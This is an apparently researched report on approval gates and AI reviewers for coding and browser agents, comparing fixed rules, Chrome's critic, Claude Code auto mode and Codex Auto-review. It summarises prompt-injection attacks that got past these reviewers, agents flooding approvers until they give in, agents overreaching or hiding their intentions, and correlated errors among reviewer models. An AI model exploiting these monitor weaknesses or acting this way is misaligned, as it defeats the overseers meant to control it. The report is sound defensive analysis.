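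Exact approvals also don't stop an agent from asking until someone gives in. In these simulations, flooding a modelled human approver with requests still succeeded 45–60% of the time even when the number of requests was capped. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully controlled agent that faced a human approver and no fixed rules, it eventually carried out a severe action in every episode. Refusing everything after the first request to the approver reduced this to 17.3% of episodes. A cap on requests helps, but only fixed rules prevented all severe actions.

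### Fifteen models as approvers

Some products now send these requests to a model rather than a person, so the quality of the description matters for AI reviewers too. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. They showed the models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks, each in three views. The first view contained only the agent's description. The second was a card that trusted code produced from the request, with the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. The third was the same card without the explanation.

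Each model judged every item in every view four times, once at temperature zero and three times at a more variable setting. This gave 34 × 3 × 4 × 15 = 6,120 decisions.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |
| Trusted card alone | 97% | About 19% |

The last figure is an average of the 15 models' individual rates.

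The models caught between 13% and 52% of the attacks from the agent's description, and at least 90% from the card with the explanation. The agent's description often contained no sign of the attack, so even a perfect reviewer could not have found it. A company unhappy with its model approver should therefore check what the model is shown before paying for a better one.

The agent's explanation did not measurably worsen these models' decisions when the card was also present. The simulated approver, by contrast, accepted whatever the agent wrote. This suggests that current models give more weight to the facts of the request when they have them.

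The measured refusal rate for harmless requests is probably too high. The researchers had filled messages and files with placeholder text instead of real content, and this text appeared on the card but not in the agent's description. Models cited it in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those, the rate would be about 2%. The placeholders can't explain why models detected attacks better from the card. Even if every attack refusal that mentioned a placeholder counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of attacks from the card.

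The test set was small and the attacks were fixed, so the 98% measures accuracy rather than resistance to steering. The experiment involved no people, so it can't show whether a better card would help a human approver as much. Under Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Kodathala and colleagues tested separately, a model's opinion can never count as a required human approval.

### What fixed rules can't judge

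The main objection to all these designs is that fixed rules can't judge meaning. A typed request to merge a spelling correction has the same form as one to merge a backdoor. The gate can check which files changed, whether the tests passed and who approved the change, but not whether the code is malicious.

The experiments support this. In the runs with real models, every attack that got past the task-bound permissions occurred in a single task, where the agent had permission to write a report and the attacker wanted a false one. Stricter checks on the tool's inputs would not have helped, because the inputs were legitimate and only the report's content was wrong. The deletions that Leong's monitor allowed were also within the rules.

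Rules can also block useful work, because no rule author foresees every legitimate action. Letting a model grant exceptions could help, since it can interpret unusual requests, but its approval alone would then be enough to allow the actions that the rules were meant to stop.

A common approach is to let a model narrow what the rules allow but never widen it. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) proposes such a design. Ordinary code checks each action's structure against a written contract. An optional layer of models can flag a concern and call in a person, but has no authority to decide. The paper supports the design with arguments and a case study on screening job applications, but offers no formal proof.

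The logic is the same as for a veto. Let P be the set of actions that the rules permit, and M the set to which the model has no objection. The system allows only actions that are in both:

allowed = P ∩ M

Whatever an attacker does to the model, the result is never larger than P.

Aljumaily and colleagues found that adding the marked text and the detector to the task-bound permissions cut successful attacks to zero on both real models. This had no visible downside on the larger model, but on the smaller one the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 71% to 44%. In the simulation with a fully controlled model, the additions made no difference, and 23.1% of episodes still ended in an unauthorised action. A model can therefore reduce everyday risk, but the company has to plan for the full set P.

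In code review, most of the danger comes from permitted actions with harmful content, such as adding a hidden backdoor. The company still depends on the judgement of its staff and its AI reviewer to find the backdoor. Fixed rules are more effective for actions with a few well-defined inputs, such as payments or changes to a machine's settings. In the repository, they can keep outsiders' changes away from sensitive files and require a person's approval, but they can't ensure that the person notices a backdoor.

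Calling in a person when the agent has read untrusted text may reduce harm from actions the agent is permitted to take. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, this cut the remaining harm from 0.69 to 0.26, although they assumed how alert the person would be.

The reply doesn't help when the rules block useful work. A model that can only narrow P adds further refusals, so the company has to correct the rules or have a person approve exceptions.

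It also leaves open who writes the rules. Task-bound permissions depend on what the user's request requires, and working that out from ordinary language may require a model. An attacker who steers that model can widen P before the gate has checked anything. Aljumaily and colleagues list this as a case their approach doesn't help with. A company could derive the permissions before the model reads any untrusted text, which would stop outsiders from using that text to change them but wouldn't stop a hostile model supplier. ElBendary would let a model draft the rules, then have ordinary code validate them and a person approve them before use. That is practical for a rule the company writes once and keeps for months, but much harder for permissions that change with every task, because someone would have to check a new set each time.

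## Reviewers that hold the gate

Fixed rules can't cover everything that a permitted action might do, so some vendors use an AI reviewer to allow or block an agent's next step, such as a click, a command or a network request. Google's Chrome browser, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex each have one.

The vendors differ most over what to show the reviewer. If it reads the web page or file that prompted an action, it can understand the action better, but whoever wrote that page or file can then try to steer the reviewer.

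### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent uses websites on a user's behalf. A planning model reads the pages and proposes each step, and a second model, the User Alignment Critic, vetoes any step it judges doesn't serve the user's stated goal. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the critic sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so that a website can't poison it directly. It doesn't list what the metadata contains. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), published eight months later, describes the same restriction.

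An attacker who steers the planner has some indirect influence over what the critic sees, because the planner has read the page and chooses the action that the metadata describes. However, it should be much harder to pass an argument through a short description of an action than to write it on a page.

Chrome also keeps a list of the sites the agent may use for each task, which limits how far a hijacked agent can get into other sites where the user is logged in. The full design separates the sites an agent may read from those where it may also click and type, but Chrome's first version tracked only the second group. Ordinary code restricts the web addresses that the model composes to known public ones, because an invented address could carry private data out. The user must confirm before the agent opens a listed sensitive site, such as a bank's, and before Chrome signs in with a stored password,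 which the model can't read. The agent should also stop before making a purchase or sending a message. Parker writes only that it "will try to" do so, while Berschadski describes explicit human approval before any high-stakes action.

The resulting rule is roughly

action runs = site permitted and critic approves and (user confirms or no confirmation needed)

The critic has a veto in this rule, so an attacker who controls its verdict still has to meet the other conditions. The first condition is weaker than it looks, though, because a variant of the critic decides whether to add a site to the list when the planner wants to open one that isn't on it. An attacker who obtained that approval could reach a site that the task doesn't need.

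### Claude Code auto mode

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Many actions never reach it. According to Anthropic's documentation, ordinary code first applies the user's and administrator's rules. A deny rule blocks an action, and an ask rule prompts the user. The code then lets the agent read files and edit most of those in its working directory. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine.

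Some users have rules that approve groups of commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular test command. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still allow a command with a destructive argument, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

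The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's actions other than read-only lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file. It doesn't receive the agent's own prose or the results that its tools return. Anthropic's engineers removed the prose so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to approve an action, and the results because hostile text usually enters through them. When they tried including both, the classifier got worse at catching overreach, possibly because a shorter record is easier to judge. Giving it only the actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

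An outsider who can change CLAUDE.md, which is often stored in the repository, can still put text in front of the classifier. The classifier does ignore auto mode settings stored in a repository, because a downloaded project could otherwise include its own exceptions. Anthropic also describes the restricted inputs only for reviews that Claude Code requests itself. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the agent's ordinary model requests, and a company shouldn't assume that the same restrictions apply there.

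The classifier follows rules written in plain language. A few block an action whatever the user says, such as the rule against sending sensitive data to outsiders. Others allow the action if the user names it exactly. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a forced push, which can overwrite the repository's history, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. Because a model interprets these rules, Anthropic recommends ordinary deny rules for anything that must never happen.

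In the example repository, the classifier's default rules would stop the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. They would let it push directly to the main copy, although Anthropic's engineers had earlier listed that as an action to block. The hosting platform's merge rule applies whether or not the classifier blocks an action, so the company should rely on that rule instead. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting, and unless the company turns it on, an approved command runs with the developer's ordinary access to the machine.

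### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs commands in a sandbox. By default, the operating system lets the agent write only in its workspace and gives its commands no network access. The agent needs no review to act within those limits. To go beyond them, it has to request approval, and Auto-review can answer in place of the user. Auto-review judges requests to run a command outside the sandbox, connect to a blocked address, edit files outside the workspace or use an outside tool that needs approval.

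OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes replacing a human reviewer with a model as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The model doesn't change the sandbox's settings, but commands it approves can run outside the sandbox, so it still gains authority that a person used to hold.

The reviewer is a Codex agent with a narrower job. It receives the exact request and a condensed transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to get missing information, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

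Under OpenAI's policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead unless another part of the policy forbids them. High-risk actions also need clear enough authorisation from the user, and the reviewer must refuse critical-risk actions. The reviewer assesses both the risk and the authorisation, so an attacker who gets it to underrate an action's risk can have that action approved without breaking any of the policy's terms.

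### One upload under each reviewer

Suppose a developer asks an agent to report a build failure to a library's maintainers. On the library's discussion page, the agent finds a request to upload the full build log to a file-sharing site. The agent proposes the same upload whether a maintainer wrote the request and the log contains nothing private, or an outside attacker wrote it and the log contains a key belonging to the developer's company.

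Chrome's critic sees a description of the upload. If the description omits the log's contents, it is the same in both cases, and the critic can't tell them apart. Auto mode's classifier can't either, because it sees the developer's request, the upload command and the destination, but not the discussion page or the log. By default, it treats a site that nobody has named as outside the company's boundary, so it would probably block both uploads. The stranger's text can't directly influence either reviewer, but the developer may have to step in to get a legitimate report sent.

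Auto-review may have the discussion page in its transcript, and it can open the log to look for keys, so it could approve the honest upload and refuse the other for the right reason. In the attack, however, the reviewer also reads the stranger's text and might be persuaded by it, as the agent was.

Trusted code can restore some of the missing context. A scanner could search the log for keys and report only whether it found any, so the stranger couldn't pass any text to the reviewer. In Claude Code, a company's own script can attach this kind of fact as a note to a tool's result, and the classifier receives the note but never the result. The note should contain only what the script has established, because text copied from the page or the log would let the stranger reach the classifier again.

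### Denials, retries and missing answers

All three products send a refusal back to the agent so that it can try something else, rather than ending the task.

| | Chrome's critic | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one denial | The planner gets feedback and revises its plan | Claude gets the reason, usually just the name of the rule | Codex gets a written reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by a workaround |
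| After repeated denials | The planner can return control to the user | After 3 in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the turn |
| If the reviewer gives no answer | Parker gives no rule | The action doesn't run | The action doesn't run |
| How the user can override it | By taking over the task | By approving the blocked action, or naming it in a message | By allowing one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer may refuse again |

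Feedback from a reviewer helps an honest agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of the refusals it receives. Feedback can also help a compromised agent by showing it what to change before the next attempt. Naming only the rule reveals less than a written reason, but it also gives an honest agent less to work with.

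A limit on denials matters because an agent can keep trying until the reviewer misses something, just as an attacker can keep submitting pull requests. An approved action resets the count of consecutive denials, so it is the higher limit that restrains a persistent agent.

A limit on denials is useful only if reaching it stops the agent. In an interactive session, Claude Code hands the decision to the user, but an unattended run may have no user to ask. Anthropic's engineers originally made Claude Code end such a run. Under the current rules, it refuses the action and lets Claude keep working. A company that leaves auto mode running overnight should therefore count denials with a script, which Claude Code allows, and stop the run when there are too many. Codex ends the turn whether or not a user is present, although its limits apply to a single turn.

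Auto mode and Auto-review both block an action if no verdict arrives. Codex also tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe, which may keep the agent from abandoning a sensible plan.

Auto mode makes an exception for reports from helper agents, which the classifier can flag but not block. When a helper finishes a job, the classifier reviews its work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a security warning. If the classifier is unavailable, Claude Code adds a note to verify the work. The classifier still judges the main agent's own commands afterwards.

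### The vendors' error rates

Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for their reviewers. Parker gives none for Chrome's critic, but says Google tests the agent with automated attacks and pays outsiders up to $20,000 for breaching its security boundaries.

| Test | Sample size | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, harmless real actions | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked |
| Auto mode, real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% missed |
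| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Auto-review, real requests to leave the sandbox | Not given | 0.9% refused |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreach | Not given | 9.7% missed |
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injection | Not given | 0.7% missed |

The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Such cases are hard to collect, and because the sample is so small, the 17% figure has a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%.

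Anthropic accepted some of these misses in return for fewer interruptions. A fast first stage checks every action that reaches the classifier, and a slower second stage rechecks those the first would block. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, or about 850 in the sample. The second stage cut the 850 to about 40 but let more overreaching actions through. This makes sense for a product whose users might otherwise choose to have no prompts at all, but a company guarding a production system might prefer the first stage's error rates.

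In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Hiding hostile text from the classifier doesn't prevent this error, because the error comes from misinterpreting the user's own words. The engineers tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

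Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the reviewer judged the other 720. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without Auto-review, all 720 actions would have interrupted a user.

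The high approval rate suggests that Auto-review causes little friction, but not that its approvals were right. OpenAI measured acceptance against requests that users had approved, and users often approve without much thought. Auto-review's catch rate for prompt injection also depends on what counts as an attack. It caught 99.3% of cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads to outsiders, but 90.2% when the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that it let these cases through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough, and that they often agreed.

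The 9.7% and 17% figures don't show that Auto-review is better at catching overreach. One test used synthetic cases and the other used real ones, and 9.7% falls within the interval for auto mode. The products have also changed. Anthropic measured a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Sonnet 5. OpenAI's reviewer ran on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI planned to remove from Codex at the end of August 2026 for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to its release notes.

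### The Apollo and Trajectory Labs tests

Anthropic also had two outside companies test auto mode, and reported both sets of results when it made the mode a default. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on a set that Anthropic had never seen.

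On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure somewhat overstates the improvement because it includes attacks that Anthropic had worked from. The separate set is better evidence that the changes help with unfamiliar attacks. If the miss rate there had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 7.8% (0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02). Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks, so it's unclear how precise any of these rates are.

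Anthropic achieved the improvement mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Claude Code runs the check for unsaved work itself and passes the answer to the classifier, so Anthropic could add useful context without showing the classifier the tool results that an attacker might have written.

The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection against Claude Code and Codex. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each ten times, for a total of 720 attempts per model and setting. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

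| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |

For Codex, the percentages correspond to 137 and 42 successful attempts, a reduction of about two-thirds. Auto-review may not account for all of the reduction. The comparison was with Full Access, a mode that removes both the sandbox and the approvals, so the sandbox could have stopped some of the attacks.

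For Claude, the test shows almost nothing about the reviewer, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the average covers the same three models that Trajectory Labs tested in auto mode, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to none could easily be chance. Auto mode also scans tool results for injected instructions and warns Claude about them, so even a larger fall wouldn't have measured the effect of the classifier alone. Ten runs of the same scenario aren't independent tests, and with the 72 scenarios as the sample, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 4% despite the result of zero.

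The comparison between the vendors is limited because the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the reported results. A real attacker could adapt to the current model and its reviewer, and would probably do better. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own tools, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. It used the versions available on 17 July 2026. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the results could differ with that version.

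### Attacks that got past the reviewers

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in July the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack that worked against both Claude Code in auto mode and Codex with Auto-review. The attack let an attacker get in through an agent that was checking third-party code for problems. The researchers used slightly older versions than Trajectory Labs did, so their finding doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result of zero.

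*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on auto mode with Opus 5, one of the models on which Trajectory Labs had recorded no successful attacks. Rehberger claims that it works 80% of the time. This figure is for a single attack and doesn't estimate how often attacks in general succeed. But an attacker needs only one reliable attack, however many others the reviewer stops.

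Restricting a reviewer's inputs therefore prevents only some attacks. An attacker who can't address the classifier can still steer the agent towards an action that looks acceptable from the little the classifier sees. A reviewer with more context has a better chance of recognising such an action, although the AI Now attack succeeded against that design too. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches with the same model, attacks and sandbox, so the published results don't show which is safer.

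OpenAI reports that its human and automated testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say they are working to fix these failures, but "do not expect this class of system to become a source of deterministic guarantees". They add that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent deliberately hiding its intentions. Such an agent could write a harmless-looking request, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

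### Whether the alternative is no check

The vendors' best argument is that many people would otherwise have no reviewer. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had approved every command that begins with "python". They argue that frequent prompts lead people to choose such settings, so a less intrusive check can make users safer even if it makes mistakes.

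The argument is sound for people who had turned the checks off. For them, the reviewer only adds a veto, so even a compromised reviewer leaves them no worse off, unless they give the agent riskier work because they trust the reviewer. For someone who reads every prompt carefully, the reviewer's approval replaces their own decision. Anthropic also draws this distinction, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for careful users. Most people are probably somewhere in between, and the study of 1,053 testers suggests that the classifier is better than a typical user at stopping openly dangerous commands.

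The argument gives less support for making a reviewer the default, because only a quarter of those Claude Code sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so it also replaces prompts that some people would have read. This is less of a concern with auto-review, because users of the ChatGPT desktop app have to enable it in the settings, where OpenAI warns that it can make mistakes.

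Companies also have options between frequent prompts and no check. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of the actions ran inside a sandbox without anyone approving them. Anthropic objects that a sandbox needs new settings for each capability and that many tasks need network access, which weakens the isolation. Codex's arrangement partly answers this objection, since the reviewer handles only the exceptions. OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter version for its own staff. Administrators require the sandbox, block certain network destinations and can forbid specific commands, and employees can't override these requirements. The company also keeps logs of approval decisions and tool results that its security team can investigate.

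A company that adopts one of these reviewers should set the surrounding limits assuming the reviewer may approve anything. An agent in a sandbox with no production keys could still spoil a day's work in its workspace, but version control can mostly undo that. If the agent can reach the customer database, a wrong approval could permanently destroy records, so the company should block such actions with a deny rule or require a person to approve them.

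## Whether a different provider gives an independent review

If a reviewer might approve anything, an obvious precaution is to add a second one from a different provider. Suppose the example company's coding agent and reviewer both run on Anthropic's models. It could add a reviewer that runs on OpenAI's. The argument is that models from one provider make similar errors because they share training data, training methods and infrastructure, so a reviewer from another provider will catch more of what the first one misses.

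Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion holds only if models from different providers also have much less in common. Software engineers once made a similar assumption about programmers. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the system compares the programs' outputs, so that one team's mistake does no harm.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some of the students had made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem, so a problem's difficulty can cause shared errors even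 when people work separately.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose a harmful change has to get past two reviewers with miss rates p₁ and p₂. Let ρ be the correlation of their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both miss exactly the same changes. The share of harmful changes that gets past both is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes, the share that both miss is 1% at ρ = 0 and 5.5% at ρ = 0.5. In the second case, the second reviewer misses 55% of the harmful changes that the first one missed.

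In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, where a person was the second check, people were also more likely to miss a command if the classifier had missed it. They blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have blocked about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. A second check can therefore add less than its accuracy suggests.

The correlation in that study works out at about 0.09. It is low partly because the testers missed far more commands than the classifier did, which meant the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.14. When two reviewers have very different miss rates, a company learns more from counting how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one catches than from the correlation.

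### How much models from different providers share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. The rate was only about two percentage points higher when both models came from the same company.

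In the first collection of models, accuracy affected agreement more than a shared provider did. The researchers' regression predicted that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their shared errors. In a second collection, of 349 models, a shared provider added almost seven points to agreement, slightly more than the same increase in accuracy did. Sharing a provider therefore increases agreement, but most of the agreement remains when the providers differ.

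A provider's name is also a poor guide to how much its models have in common with other providers' models. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They grouped the models by accuracy, compared each one only with models from other developers, and found that mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. A company that picks the best model from each of two providers may therefore get less variety than it would from two weaker ones.

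The 60% figure can't serve as ρ because it describes which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, but a gate depends on how often both are wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this directly with nine models from seven companies, which judged how one sentence related to another. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

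| Pair of models | Correlation of errors | Joint miss rate if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Same company, average | 0.44 | 4.9% |
| Different companies, average | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Different companies, lowest | 0.16 | 2.4% |
| Different companies, highest | 0.60 | 6.4% |

On these figures, changing provider reduces the joint miss rate by less than half a percentage point on average, while the choice of pair can change it by four points. The comparison is rough because only two of the pairs came from the same provider. But the three most similar pairs all combined models from different providers, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar, so a company should measure the overlap between the particular models it plans to use.

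The same correlation limits how much a larger panel can help. Kohli converts a panel of k judges with an average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of ρ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

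Kohli's questions were often ambiguous, and people disagreed about many of them. Judges shared errors somewhat less often on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed, but nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli cautions that the correlation between judges' errors may be different in code review.

### Whether models favour their own work

A reviewer may also be lenient towards code that its own model wrote. Researchers call this self-preference, and it would be a separate reason to use another provider's model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) had 12 models judge whether programs passed each test in a set, and counted how often a model marked a failed test as passed.

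Eight of the 12 models made this mistake significantly more often with their own code than with code from unrelated models. Two Claude models made it about 1.7 to 1.8 times as often. GPT-5 made it about 20 times as often, but it was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, so that ratio probably compares two small error rates.

Favouritism is one possible explanation for self-preference, and correlated error is another. A model that misunderstands a problem may write the wrong code and then misunderstand the problem again when it reviews that code. In that case, another provider's model will help only if it understands the problem correctly.

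Bias is also hard to separate from quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model that writes better answers than its rivals is right to prefer them, and that early studies counted this preference as bias. Newer studies disagree even about the direction of the effect. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own output down the most, yet it was among the models that judged their own code leniently in the tests by Pombal and colleagues.

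Hiding who wrote the code may not remove a model's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model it tested ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the authors' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In Chae, Kim and colleagues' *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source, but judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own even when it wasn't. The results may differ because these judges scored choices rather than written text, so they had no writing style to respond to.

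A company can therefore remove the coding agent's name from a pull request before review, which takes little effort, but it shouldn't expect much benefit. Switching providers isn't a complete remedy either. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The pattern also appeared with models from outside the judge's own family.

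### Tests of reviewers from two providers

The most direct test is to have models from two providers review the same work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) did this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material, according to the experiment's logs. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 85.

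The extra 21 may be due to GPT-5.4's ability rather than its provider. On the 29 pieces for which Song had complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be chance. A lightweight Gemini model, also from another provider, found only 20% of the errors on average, compared with 27% for Claude reviewing its own work.

Song's counts also allow an estimate of ρ for reviews of this kind. In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors. They both missed 65, which gives a correlation of about 0.31. If two reviewers with that correlation each missed 10% of harmful changes, 3.8% would get past both. The correlation is a rough estimate because Claude's result was the best of three runs, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and because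 Song matched findings to errors with an automatic method that nobody checked by hand.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of using a second provider depended on which model wrote the code and which reviewed it. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. Without running any code, a reviewer then either returned each solution unchanged or rewrote it.

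| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13. It did much better when it reviewed its own work, repairing 21 and breaking six. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's solutions was better still, but the reviewed solutions were no better than Claude's own without review. Using a stronger reviewer seems to matter more than using a different model. These reviewers broke solutions by rewriting the code, which a reviewer with only a veto couldn't have done.

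CrossAudit, a system for checking AI-written work, will not run if the same company supplies the writer and the auditor. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested it on short programs written by a small Claude model. After eight readings, an OpenAI auditor had blocked 30.0% of the defective programs, and the rate for a stronger Claude model was about 26 percentage points lower.

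False alarms weaken this evidence for using another provider. The OpenAI auditor blocked 16.0% of the correct programs, compared with 3.3% for the Claude auditor. When Dong counted every finding rather than only those serious enough to block a program, the Claude auditor found problems in 59.1% of the defective programs and the OpenAI auditor in 34.5%, though the Claude auditor also raised more false alarms. Much of the original difference therefore reflected how serious a problem had to be for each model to block a program. The two models also ran with different settings, so the test can't isolate the effect of the provider.

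### Shared causes outside the models

Two reviewers can make the same mistake because they read the same inadequate material. Kodathala and colleagues describe one attack in which the agent's account of its action was incomplete. All 15 models they tested, from nine companies, approved the action based on that account but refused it when trusted code showed them what the agent was really about to do.

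An incomplete specification causes similar problems. In Dong's study, auditors from the first three model families all failed to flag 57 defective programs. Two models later examined these cases and agreed that in 44 of them, the specification didn't settle what the program should have done. Another provider's model would have had to guess too, so a clearer specification would help more than a different provider.

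The software that runs the reviewers can also be a shared cause of failure. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe a system they built in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's work. In simulated faults, an early version counted a clean verdict as a complete review even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. The defect affected both providers' reviewers because the same program delivered the material to each.

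Xu and Chen fixed this and now require proof that the reviewer received everything. Their small pilot found important problems in eight of 20 tasks, as judged by another Claude model, but it had no same-provider reviews for comparison.

A different kind of check may give more independence than a different provider. Dong also planted faults in 140 sets of scientific data. A program that applied fixed rules from the data's documentation flagged 92 of them, and an AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 or so expected if their misses were independent, and the correlation of their misses was about 0.07. Dong chose the faults, and they differed from Song's, so the gap between 0.07 and Song's 0.31 is only suggestive.

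Another of Dong's tests shows why ordinary code and an AI auditor complement each other. Code that traced each number in a report to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records. It caught none of the 25 reports whose records contained the same false result, because the report and its records matched. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The example company may therefore get more for its money from better tests or a rule-based scanner than from a second model.

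### Voting among three reviewers

A company that uses several models needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose it has three reviewers that err independently, and each misses 10% of harmful changes and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that a compromised reviewer approves whatever the attacker submits.

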